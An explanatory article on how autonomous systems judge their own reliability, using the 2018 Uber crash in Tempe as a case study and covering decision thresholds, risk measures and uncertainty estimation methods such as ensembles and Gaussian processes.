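# Self-assessment in autonomous systems: judging when a system is qualified to decide

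## What it means for a system to be qualified to decide

In robotics and machine learning, self-assessment is any process by which a system estimates how reliable its own outputs or actions are. Driverless cars, drones, robot arms and software agents all sometimes act on wrong conclusions. A system that can identify its doubtful conclusions can slow down, gather more data or pass the decision to a person. Several researchers frame self-assessment as judging whether a system is qualified to make a decision, meaning that what it perceives, what it has learned and what it can physically do support that decision.

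### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data, obtained from Uber, to set out the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her first, at about 350 feet. The classifications after that came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

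| Seconds before impact | Class the software gave her | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
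| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classed her as a pedestrian, but switching between wrong labels did more damage than the labels themselves. The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, which recorded its previously detected positions, and from a goal assigned to its class. For example, a vehicle in a lane would probably follow the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the history. An object classed as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical file from the same investigation, adds that such an object counted as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. The software therefore treated a woman walking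 across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the adjacent lane.

The software did not place the pedestrian in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when its plan to steer around her had just become impossible. Stopping in time would have required braking harder than the 7 metres per second squared that Uber allowed the software. Uber had also designed the software to pause for one second in such emergencies, which it called action suppression, because it worried about violent braking for hazards that did not exist. No alert sounded when the pause began. The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the software then sounded an alert. Its rule was to brake at its limit only if that would prevent the collision, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph,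 and touched the brake 0.7 seconds after it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. They also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software drove. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Failed self-assessment therefore explains only part of the crash. But by the agency's calculation, a driver could have stopped short of the pedestrian by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, and all the software's switching between "vehicle" and "other" happened within that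 time. While the car could still have stopped, its data contained good evidence that the software had not reliably identified what was ahead, but the system was not designed to respond to that evidence by driving more cautiously.

### From sensing to action

Most autonomous machines process information in stages, each using the output of the one before. Sensors collect raw measurements. Perception software turns them into objects with classes, positions and speeds, and in a car it also predicts where those objects will go. A planner picks a motion, and the brakes, motors or steering carry it out. If the perception software labels an object "standing still, not in our path", the planner has no reason to brake for it, and if the label comes without a measure of its uncertainty, the planner cannot allow for the chance that it is wrong.

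A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. Uber's software used the classes vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other. Training data are the examples from which a learning program sets its internal parameters. Deployment data are the inputs the program receives in use, which may not resemble the training data. A policy is the part of a system that maps what the system perceives to what it does. In the Uber car, the rule that delayed braking for a second was part of the policy, so improving the classifier would not have removed it.

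An overconfident action is one that a system chooses because it overestimates its chance of being right. Suppose a planner brakes whenever it estimates less than a 95% chance that an object will stay out of its lane. It estimates 99% for a particular object and drives on, but objects in similar cases stay out only 80% of the time. Driving on is overconfident because an accurate estimate would have made the planner brake. If the threshold had been 70%, the planner would have driven on with either estimate, so the error would not have affected its action.

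The Tempe crash fits this definition only loosely. The NTSB timeline lists the software's object classifications and predicted paths but not the probabilities it assigned to them, so we can't tell how confident the software was. The timeline does show that the car held about 44 mph based on predictions that its next readings repeatedly contradicted.

### Where the idea came from

In robotics, the idea goes back to work on robots that mapped mines and tunnels, some flooded or full of smoke, where people could hardly go in to help. *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (Morris, 2007), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a problem it calls operational uncertainty, which is ambiguity about the robot's own state while it carries out a task. The causes include unexpected disturbances, failing hardware, and software that rests on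 false assumptions. To address the problem, Morris proposed robotic introspection, in which the robot monitors its own computational state and treats its operating modes much as it treats a tunnel, as a space to map, locate itself in and plan through.

In *Knowing When We Don't Know*, Grimmett, Paul and colleagues (2013) asked how "qualified" a single classifier is to judge the case before it, given its prior experience, which usually means its training data. Roboticists usually scored classifiers by precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the classifier finds). Both scores ignore confidence, so two classifiers can tie on both even if one is uncertain when it errs and the other is certain. This difference matters greatly when a car misses a red light, because only the uncertain classifier gives the rest of the system a reason to check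 again. Grimmett and colleagues doubted that training data would be enough because the standard theory assumes that training and deployment examples come independently from the same distribution, and a robot that works for months in the open will eventually encounter things that its examples did not represent.

Three years later, in *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) extended the question to the whole perception system of a small drone flying through forest. They credit Morris with bringing introspection into robotics and adopt his idea that it should sit outside the normal flow of data and observe all of it. They were concerned that once a perception module passes on an overconfident output, every later stage builds on it. Grimmett and colleagues had looked for signs of trouble in the classifier's output, but Daftry and colleagues looked in the incoming images,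 arguing that software may be able to recognise a hard image even when it cannot interpret it correctly.

Over those nine years, "qualified" came to mean different things, and a system might be qualified in one sense but not another. Morris considered the condition of the machine, Grimmett and colleagues considered a single judgement measured against past examples, and Daftry and colleagues considered the chance that perception would fail a specific task on the current image.

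### Four questions that can get different answers

It helps to split the idea of being qualified to decide into four questions, written here in the first person for brevity. In a real system, a calculation answers each one.

- How unsure is this output? An uncertainty estimate answers this: a number or distribution attached to one output, such as 60% bicycle and 40% vehicle.
- Have I met conditions like these? The answer comes from comparing the present input or surroundings with those in the training data or in past operation.
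- Am I about to be wrong? A failure predictor answers this. It is a second model, often one that has learned from the first model's past successes and failures.
- Can I do this task to the required standard? This is a question of competence: the ability to complete a given task, in given conditions, to a standard that an evaluator sets.

In Tempe, Uber's car was driving in very familiar conditions but was not competent to handle what happened. NTSB found that Uber's fleet had driven the route some 50,000 times. The road was dry, the car was within the 45 mph that Uber permitted, and Uber had not restricted driving at night. But the designers had not programmed the software to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could therefore predict a crossing only after it had continuously classified someone as a pedestrian and observed her speed, even though Uber's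 operators told investigators that they did meet people crossing mid-block.

A classifier can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs, as some were when Grimmett and colleagues trained them on two kinds of road sign and then showed them a third. Inputs that are familiar but difficult, which Daftry and colleagues point to, are at least as much of a problem. A camera may produce a badly overexposed frame on a street it has filmed a hundred times, and a novelty check based only on the street will accept that frame.

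Whether a system is in doubt and whether it is about to make an error are separate questions. An unsure system is more likely to be wrong, but uncertainty estimates are often inaccurate. *Introspective perception for mobile robots*, a University of Texas thesis, explains that many perception algorithms calculate their uncertainty under assumptions that fail in the real world, such as perfect data association, which means always knowing which measurement belongs to which object. The resulting figure is only a weak lower bound on the real uncertainty. The Uber software violated the data association assumption each time it treated the same woman as a new object. Any uncertainty estimate that accepted the object as new would have left out the largest source of error.

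Competence is the most distinct from the other concepts, such as uncertainty and confidence. A hospital delivery robot may be very uncertain whether an object in the corridor is a box or a suitcase, yet still deliver on time because it can drive around either one. A robot arm may identify a full water jug correctly and with justified confidence, but be too weak to lift it. Competence also depends on the task's requirements. If a delivery takes eight minutes, the robot is competent under a ten-minute limit but not under a five-minute one, even though its camera images and probabilities are the same in both cases.

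According to Cao et al. (2023), a robot that assesses itself at a task needs the algorithms the task requires, a standard for acceptable performance, and an estimate of its own performance to compare with that standard. They distinguish this from robotic introspection, which they describe as focusing on detecting unusual operating modes or inputs. Even an accurate estimate of uncertainty about an output does not provide the standard, which someone has to supply from outside the system.

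### Before, during and after the task

A system can also assess itself before, during and after a task. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Robot Self-Assesment (MURI)* project aims to build robots that measure and convey their proficiency at all three stages, partly so that a team of people and robots can decide who should do what. Aaron Steinfeld, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, said in The Robot Report's *Teaching robots to assess their performance* (2018) that robots were ill-equipped to do this at any of the three stages.

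Assessments made beforehand usually rely on simulation or past experience. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) argues that such assessments predict poorly in changing conditions, because the environment or task may change after the start and other agents may interfere. The Uber car had a check of this kind. Its software would engage only on a route that Uber had already mapped, and the operator had to judge the weather. The car rightly passed, but the check had no bearing on a person who would step into the road 19 minutes later.

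The car also assessed itself during the drive, in a limited way. It continuously matched its surroundings against the map, and it would hand control back to the operator if it neared the edge of the mapped area or if a sensor or the data recording failed. This mechanism worked once on that trip, about 19 minutes before the crash. The operator took control three seconds after the alert and re-engaged the software ten seconds later. The changing label did not trigger a handback, and the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. More health checks would not be enough to establish whether the car was qualified to decide. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* notes that monitoring a robot's "vitals" can reveal that something has degraded without showing whether the task will suffer.

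Uber relied on people to assess the system's behaviour afterwards. Operators tagged odd behaviour on a tablet, and staff reviewed segments of the recorded video. After the crash, the company changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when its classification changes, allows for pedestrians who cross mid-block, and no longer delays emergency braking. In a simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to prevent the collision. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied in detail, so the result is evidence that the company had fixed this fault, but much weaker evidence about faults nobody had yet found.

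## How risk turns confidence into a decision

A confidence figure alone does not determine what a machine should do. The planner described earlier braked whenever it estimated less than a 95% chance that an object would stay out of its lane, and someone had to choose that threshold. Standard decision theory derives such a threshold from risk, which combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be.

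### The threshold for going

Take an invented car approaching a spot where there may be an obstacle. Its classifier gives a probability p that something blocks the path, and the car can go or stop. Going costs nothing if the road is clear, and stopping costs nothing if it isn't. Driving into an obstacle costs C_collision, and halting on an open road costs C_stop. An action's expected loss is its average cost over many cases with the same p, so going has an expected loss of p × C_collision and stopping has one of (1 − p) × C_stop. The car should go only when

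p × C_collision < (1 − p) × C_stop,

which rearranges to

p < C_stop / (C_stop + C_collision).

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop when the probability that the road is blocked exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A car that is 99.8% sure the road is clear should still stop, because the remaining 0.2% is above that threshold.

In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (2016), Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues used the same two actions to extend their earlier work on "qualified" classifiers from confidence to decisions. They note that the costs reverse in driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking, where a person is already driving, so missing a chance to brake is less serious than braking hard for nothing. If a needless stop cost 1,000 and a miss cost 1, the system should brake only when the probability of a hazard is above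 0.999. Uber's worry about violent braking for nonexistent hazards amounts to a high C_stop, even though software was driving the car.

Suppose the classifier is overconfident. It gives a probability of 0.0001 that the road is blocked, but in cases like this one something blocks the road one time in a hundred. The expected loss calculated from the classifier's figure is 0.1 for going and 0.9999 for stopping, so the car goes. The true expected loss is 10 for going and 0.99 for stopping. The formula includes no check on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency.

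### Declining to choose

A machine can often avoid committing to an answer, for example by looking again or handing over to a person. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, worked out when a machine should reject a character instead of naming it, giving separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Highleyman (1962) credits Chow with the general solution for minimising expected loss, in which the machine always makes the same decision on the same input.

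In the simplest version, usually called Chow's rule, every error has a loss of 1 and every rejection has a loss of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes and c = 0.2. The system predicts the positive class when its probability is above 0.8 and the negative class when it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the estimate only needs to be on the correct side of each threshold.

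The range of p in which the car defers is lopsided because its mistakes have unequal losses. Suppose deferring has a loss of 0.2. Going has an expected loss of 1,000p, so deferring is better than going when p is above 0.0002. Stopping has an expected loss of 1 − p, so deferring is better than stopping when p is below 0.8. The car therefore defers when p is between 0.0002 and 0.8. At the true probability of 0.01, the expected loss is 0.2 for deferring, 0.99 for stopping and 10 for going. But the overconfident classifier outputs 0.0001, which is below the range, so the car goes.

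The flat 0.2 for deferring also assumes that whoever takes over makes no mistakes. If a human operator missed one obstacle in ten, deferring at p = 0.01 would add 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1 to the expected loss, for a total of 1.2, and stopping would be better. Such misses are a realistic possibility, since Uber's operator in Tempe was streaming a television show.

Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derives a general relation for calculating the error rate from how often the system rejects inputs at each threshold. This is convenient, but it depends on the probabilities being right. An overconfident classifier rejects very little at any threshold, so the calculation would underestimate its error rate.

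### Errors made with near-certainty

Raising C_collision makes the reckless car stop only if the threshold falls below the obstacle probability its classifier reported. At 10,000 the threshold is just under 0.0001, barely below the reported probability, so the car stops instead of driving on. If the classifier had reported one in a million, C_collision would have to be about a million, and the car would then stop on every clear road where the classifier reported a higher probability than that.

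The inflated cost also makes some sound decisions wrong. Suppose the classifier reports a probability of 0.0005 and that figure is accurate. Going has a real expected loss of 0.5 and stopping one of nearly 1, yet the car with C_collision set to 10,000 stops. Grimmett and colleagues argue that designers should state the true costs and get the probabilities right, rather than adjust the costs until the robot behaves as desired. Raising the cost of a miss makes a machine safer without too many needless stops only if most of its mistakes occur at probabilities near the middle of the scale, where a modest increase in the cost is enough to make it stop.

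They illustrated this with two simulated classifiers, each wrong a quarter of the time. One was equally likely to be wrong at every probability it reported, and the other was wrong only when it reported a probability near 0.5. The researchers drew 2,000 cases with an obstacle and 5,000 without, kept the penalty for a needless stop at 1, and raised the penalty for missing an obstacle from 1 to 10 million. As that penalty rose, the classifier that erred only when unsure became steadily more cautious, until its total penalty levelled off at that of stopping on every clear road. The other classifier still made catastrophic mistakes, and its total penalty was never the lower of the two at any ratio of penalties.

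The evidence from real classifiers is weaker. The original paper tested seven on images of traffic lights, pedestrians and cars, and reported that classifiers that average over many possible boundaries between classes made better decisions than those that use a single boundary. A corrigendum withdrew that claim. Because of a setting in the calibration software, one type of single-boundary classifier, the support vector machine, never returned a probability between roughly one in a million and 0.0025, and some cases that belonged in that range were given probabilities below one in a million. The invented car's threshold of 0.001 lies in the same range, so a case that should have been given a probability of 0.002, which would have made the car stop, could have looked almost perfectly safe. After the correction, the averaging classifiers still seemed somewhat better at assigning high uncertainty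 to their wrong answers, but the difference no longer led consistently to better decisions. The simulation establishes the principle by construction, but it is still unclear whether the choice among these classifiers matters much in practice.

### Looking past the average

At p = 0.01, going has an expected loss of 10, the same as a detour that always has a loss of 10 but never hits anyone. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would be content to hear that her car does not crash on average. They compare risk measures, which are functions that turn a distribution of losses into one number.

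They most often use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss across a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If that share is 5% and the car goes at p = 0.01, the worst five outcomes in every hundred are one collision, with a loss of 1,000, and four safe passages, with no loss. CVaR is therefore 1,000 / 5 = 200. For the detour, it is 10. A related measure, value at risk (VaR), is the smallest loss that outcomes exceed no more than 5% of the time. If the car goes, VaR is zero because 99% of outcomes have no loss, and it would still be zero if the loss from a collision were a billion.

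| Measure, at p = 0.01 | Going | Stopping | Axioms satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 0.99 | All six |
| VaR, worst 5% | 0 | 1 | All but subadditivity |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 200 | 1 | All six |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 1 | All six |
| Mean plus variance | 9,910 | 1.00 | Translation invariance and law invariance |

The axioms in the last column are the core of Majumdar and Pavone's argument. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover what the robot may cost, and ask what any sensible deposit must satisfy:

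- Monotonicity: a robot that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other fails.
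- Comonotone additivity: that discount disappears if their costs always rise and fall together.
- Law invariance: only the distribution of costs matters, and not which event causes which cost.

Measures that break these rules can lead to choices that nobody would defend. Majumdar and Pavone give one controller costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely conditions, and another costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second, whose costs vary less. Choosing the lower score therefore means choosing the second controller. They say this measure satisfies only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance, since a fixed extra cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged. VaR fails in a different way. Suppose the car passes two independent junctions, each with a 4% chance of a collision.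 At the 5% level each junction has a VaR of zero, so a designer who checked them one at a time would find no risk. But the chance of at least one collision is 7.8%, so the VaR of the whole trip is 1,000.

Every measure that satisfies all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different shares. These measures range from expected loss to the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone recommend them for robots but doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit low-level control. A humanoid robot that must hold its torso upright while looking at a target cannot do the two tasks separately, so it's unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean.

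Majumdar and Pavone also warn that CVaR can give contradictory verdicts on the same plan over time. Suppose a plan is acceptable if the worst two-thirds of its outcomes have an average cost of no more than 12. The road is equally likely to be dry or wet. The plan costs 12 on a dry road, and 24, 0 or 0 with equal chance on a wet one. The worst two-thirds average 12 on either road, so the plan will pass once the car has detected the road's condition. Before then, the six equally likely costs are 12, 12, 12, 24, 0 and 0. The worst four average 15, so the plan fails. Working backwards and assessing each step by the risk of the step after it removes the contradiction. Here it gives 12 at the start as well, so the plan passes. They concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

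None of this corrects a bad probability, although CVaR leaves some margin for error. With only two outcomes and a small p, averaging over the worst 5% of cases multiplies the expected loss of going by 20, which lowers the threshold from 0.001 to 0.00005. A reported probability that is up to about 20 times too low therefore does no harm, but the car still goes if the classifier reports 0.00001 when the true probability is 0.01.

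### Perception errors that change the plan

Perception software draws a box around each object it detects, and it can miss an object, report one that isn't there or put the box in the wrong place. These errors matter to the extent that they lead to a worse action, so risk-aware perception weights them by their consequences for the plan. The usual accuracy scores don't include this weighting. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the score exactly as much as missing one 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

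They convert each error into the driving effort it would require. For a missed object moving at a steady speed, the braking needed is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the distance left after the car's reaction time. A car doing 15 metres per second towards a stationary object 30 metres away, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, must brake at 4.4 metres per second squared, which is above their critical level of 4. At 60 metres it needs only 2.0. For a phantom object, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for it.

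Across three detection systems and two sets of recorded drives, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the chosen thresholds. The weighting also changed which system looked better. On one set, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239) but a third less needless braking, because its phantoms required less braking on average. These figures are most useful for finding cases to examine. The filter for possible collisions ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on the same set were off the vehicle's path. The calculation also needs the true positions of objects, so a car cannot run it on the road.

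The weights can also be used in training. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changes the measure of overlap between a predicted box and the real object so that the parts nearest the car count for more. Each point's weight is the distance from the car to the object's centre divided by the distance from the car to that point, with the ratio raised to a power. If the centre is 10 metres away and the power is 4, a point at 8 metres counts about five times as much as a point at 12. Training therefore penalises a box more for being slightly too far away, which might let a planner drive into the back of a truck, than for being slightly too close.

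They added this term to the training of SparseDrive, a system that learns perception and planning together, and averaged ten training runs for each version. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the standard detection score slipped from 52.4% to 51.5%. This is what one would expect if the standard score counts many errors that don't matter. The gain is only about three fewer collisions per 10,000 planned paths, and the test used recorded traffic, which cannot react to the car. The weighting also only approximates the consequences of an error. It depends on where in an object the error lies, and it treats a truck parked across the street the same as one at the same distance in the car's lane. Liao and colleagues suggest adding time to collision, road layout and other drivers' intentions.

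### Injury and delay on one scale

All these calculations require the costs of a collision and a delay to be in the same unit. Majumdar and Pavone assume, before stating their six axioms, that costs are expressed in money. Many people would reject that assumption. A needless stop delays a passenger by a few seconds, while a collision may kill someone outside the car who never agreed to the exchange. If no amount of saved time is worth a life, the ratio of 1,000 to 1 measures nothing, and the threshold derived from it is arbitrary.

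Any car that moves has some probability of collision at which it will stop, even if nobody wrote down the costs. A designer who sets that threshold at 0.001 is treating one collision as equal to 999 needless stops. Designers therefore can't avoid trading collisions against needless stops, though this doesn't show that any particular ratio is right. Grimmett and colleagues prefer to state the costs openly because they think costs are usually easier to quantify than a probability threshold.

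A chance constraint avoids stating the ratio. The designer caps the probability of harm, and the car minimises delay among the plans that respect the cap. Someone still has to choose the cap and say what it covers. Even with a limit of 0.001 per decision, a car that ran right at the limit would have a 63% chance of at least one collision over 1,000 independent decisions. The rule also treats all risks below the cap as equally acceptable, so the car may take a risk of 0.0009 to save one second. And because a sudden stop can also injure people, the car may sometimes have no available action that satisfies the constraint.

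Majumdar and Pavone add that chance constraints do not account for severity. They suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, but a cap on the chance that a loss exceeds some level does not reflect how far the loss exceeds it. VaR has the same flaw. A designer could instead cap the CVaR of injury, which would require a scale for comparing a bruise with a death, but not for comparing either with a late arrival.

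Worst-case rules need no probabilities, so a classifier's overconfidence cannot affect them, but they can prevent a system from acting at all. The invented car would stop for any p above zero, and Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash "would never leave the garage". Designers can let it move by shortening the list of outcomes it must guard against, but a designer who removes an outcome treats its probability as zero, which is also overconfident. Majumdar and Pavone consider worst-case rules justifiable for narrow control tasks, such as keeping a robot on a path that something else has already chosen.

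For collisions with people, the most defensible of these rules seems to be a cap on the probability of harm over a whole trip, with expected loss used to choose among the plans that meet it. Others can inspect the cap, and it keeps the system from exceeding that level of risk to save a few seconds. This rule relies on accurate small probabilities as much as the cost formula does. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning which risk measure to use from how people judge risk in the application at hand. The result would reflect the judgments of whoever supplied the examples, and passengers and pedestrians may well disagree.

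## What uncertainty estimates measure and what they miss

The rules for turning confidence into a decision all take the probability p as given. A classifier may output 0.5 for an obstacle because the image is too blurred for anyone to read, or because its training data held nothing like the object in view. The car stops either way, but an engineer would address the first problem with a better camera and the second with more training data.

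### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce.

The usual measure of doubt is entropy. For a set of class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

in bits. With two classes, a 50/50 output has an entropy of 1 bit, a 99/1 output has 0.08 and a certain one has 0. Normalised entropy divides H by its largest possible value so that it always runs from 0 to 1. For two classes it is the same number.

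The entropy of one output can't show which kind of doubt is present. For that, engineers compare several models that all fit the training data, called the members of an ensemble. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members represents the aleatoric part, because this uncertainty remains whichever member is right. The remainder is the disagreement between members, which represents the epistemic part. This disagreement is called mutual information, and *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes it as how much the model's predictions would change if one knew the correct parameters.

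| Probability of an obstacle from each member | Average | Total (bits) | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half give 0.01, half give 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All give 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The top two ensembles have the same average prediction and total uncertainty, but nearly all the uncertainty is aleatoric in one and epistemic in the other. The bottom ensemble scores low on both kinds, and would do so whether or not there was an obstacle, because the formula doesn't use the true answer.

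### Where the doubt comes from

A single model gets its probability from one boundary. A support vector machine, for example, places a boundary between two classes of training examples with the widest possible gap on either side. It scores a new input by its signed distance from that boundary, and an S-shaped curve fitted to held-out examples converts the score into a probability. A neural network computes a raw score for each class and rescales the scores to sum to 1, so scores of 4 and 0 become 98% and 2%. In both cases, an input far from the boundary gets high confidence even if it is also far from every training example. Many other boundaries would have separated the training examples just as well and might have put this input on the other side, but the model keeps only one.

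A Gaussian process classifier starts with a probability distribution over all the scoring functions it might use. A formula called a kernel sets how similar the scores of two inputs should be. In a common kernel the similarity is exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the inputs and l is a length scale fitted in training. Similarity is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three. Training shifts the weight towards functions that fit the examples, and the process then gives a mean score and a variance for each new input. The variance is small near the examples and grows back to its original size far from all of them, where the mean also returns to its starting value, usually zero. The classifier averages the probability over the distribution of possible scores. If the S-shaped curve that converts scores to probabilities is the cumulative normal curve, a mean score of 2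 gives a probability of 0.98 with no variance but only 0.74 with a variance of 9.

Ensembles approximate this averaging with a few models. In a random forest, each decision tree trains on a different random sample of the examples and the features, and the probability of a class is the share of trees that vote for it. Because each tree votes for a single class, its entropy is zero, so the formula above would count all of the forest's uncertainty as disagreement, even when the cause is a blurred image. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. Each network outputs probabilities, and the ensemble averages them.

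Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times with different units switched off, and treat the runs as members of an ensemble. This requires storing only one network, but 100 runs take about 100 times as much computing as one, which matters on a drone.

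### Seven classifiers and five unseen road signs

The founding experiment in robotics compared these sources of doubt directly. In 2016, Grimmett and colleagues trained seven classifiers to tell German stop signs from "lorries prohibited" signs, using 200 images of each. All seven had a perfect F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1.000 on another 200 images of each sign, so the usual measures showed no difference between them.

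Grimmett and colleagues then showed the classifiers five kinds of sign that neither class covered: roadworks ahead, keep left, 70 km/h, yield and right ahead. The classifiers could only answer "stop" or "lorries prohibited", so every answer would be wrong and the best available response was high uncertainty. They repeated the training and testing 40 times for each unseen sign, resampling the images each time, and averaged the normalised entropy.

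| Classifier | Source of its probability | Lowest to highest mean entropy across the five signs | 70 km/h sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, non-linear | Average over functions | 0.55 to 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian process, linear | Average over functions | 0.57 to 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Informative vector machine (a Gaussian process that uses 40% of the examples) | Average over functions | 0.54 to 0.93 | 0.54 |
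| Random forest | Votes of 500 trees | 0.39 to 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine, non-linear | One boundary | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine, linear | One boundary | 0.18 to 0.71 | 0.32 |
| LogitBoost | One boundary | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.01 |

LogitBoost also uses 500 trees, but it trains them in sequence, fitting each one mainly to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds their outputs into a single score. This produces one boundary, and the model's predictions were almost certain even for signs that were not in its training data. An entropy of 0.06 corresponds to about 99.3% confidence.

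The gap between the Gaussian processes and LogitBoost is very large. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that averaging over decision boundaries gives better uncertainty estimates than committing to one. On one of the signs, mean entropy was 0.66 for the linear support vector machine and 0.76 for the random forest, a small difference, although the support vector machine's entropy varied far more from image to image.

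For the 70 km/h sign, even the family of classifiers that did best overall had an entropy of 0.54, which corresponds to about 88% confidence in one of the two wrong answers. Grimmett and colleagues attribute this to the sign's similarity to "lorries prohibited". A Gaussian process becomes unsure when an input is far from its training examples, and this sign was close to them.

The random forest had the opposite fault. When Grimmett and colleagues trained the classifiers to find traffic lights, pedestrians and cars, its probabilities were rarely far from 0.5, whether it was right or wrong. With a cut-off of 0.5, it missed 40% of the pedestrians, while the support vector machines and Gaussian processes missed about 13%. The researchers say such a classifier may be introspective, but is less useful than one that can also be confident when it is right.

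They also tested these real classifiers with rising penalties for a miss. In the corrected results, the forest avoided heavily penalized misses only because it was uncertain about everything. Every linear classifier made catastrophic decisions on at least one of the three image sets, including the linear Gaussian process, which made them on the car images.

A Gaussian process measures distance through its kernel, which may warp the original features in ways that are hard to inspect. A new class of object is therefore not guaranteed to land far from the training examples. Grimmett and colleagues themselves write that this calls into question "the sanity of using distance" in kernel space as a measure of uncertainty.

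### Deep networks in changed conditions

Grimmett and colleagues left deep neural networks for later work. Three years later, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues published *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a large comparison that researchers still cite. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Their main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

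For every method, the gap widened as the distortion grew stronger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the gap in the worst quarter of the distorted sets was at least 0.29 for a single network, 0.17 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.11 for an ensemble of ten. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the figures were 0.16, 0.11 and 0.05. An ensemble of five gave most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensembles' advantage probably did not come from size alone.

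They also tested temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. With a constant of 2, for example, the scores of 4 and 0 would give 88% confidence instead of 98%. The method corrects overconfidence well on familiar images. On the distorted CIFAR-10 images, however, it still left a gap between confidence and accuracy of at least 0.18 in the worst quarter of cases, and on a set of online advertising data with scrambled features, its predictions scored worse than the unscaled ones.

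*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent network designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas older ones tended to be overconfident. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the recent designs' calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older designs' error rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

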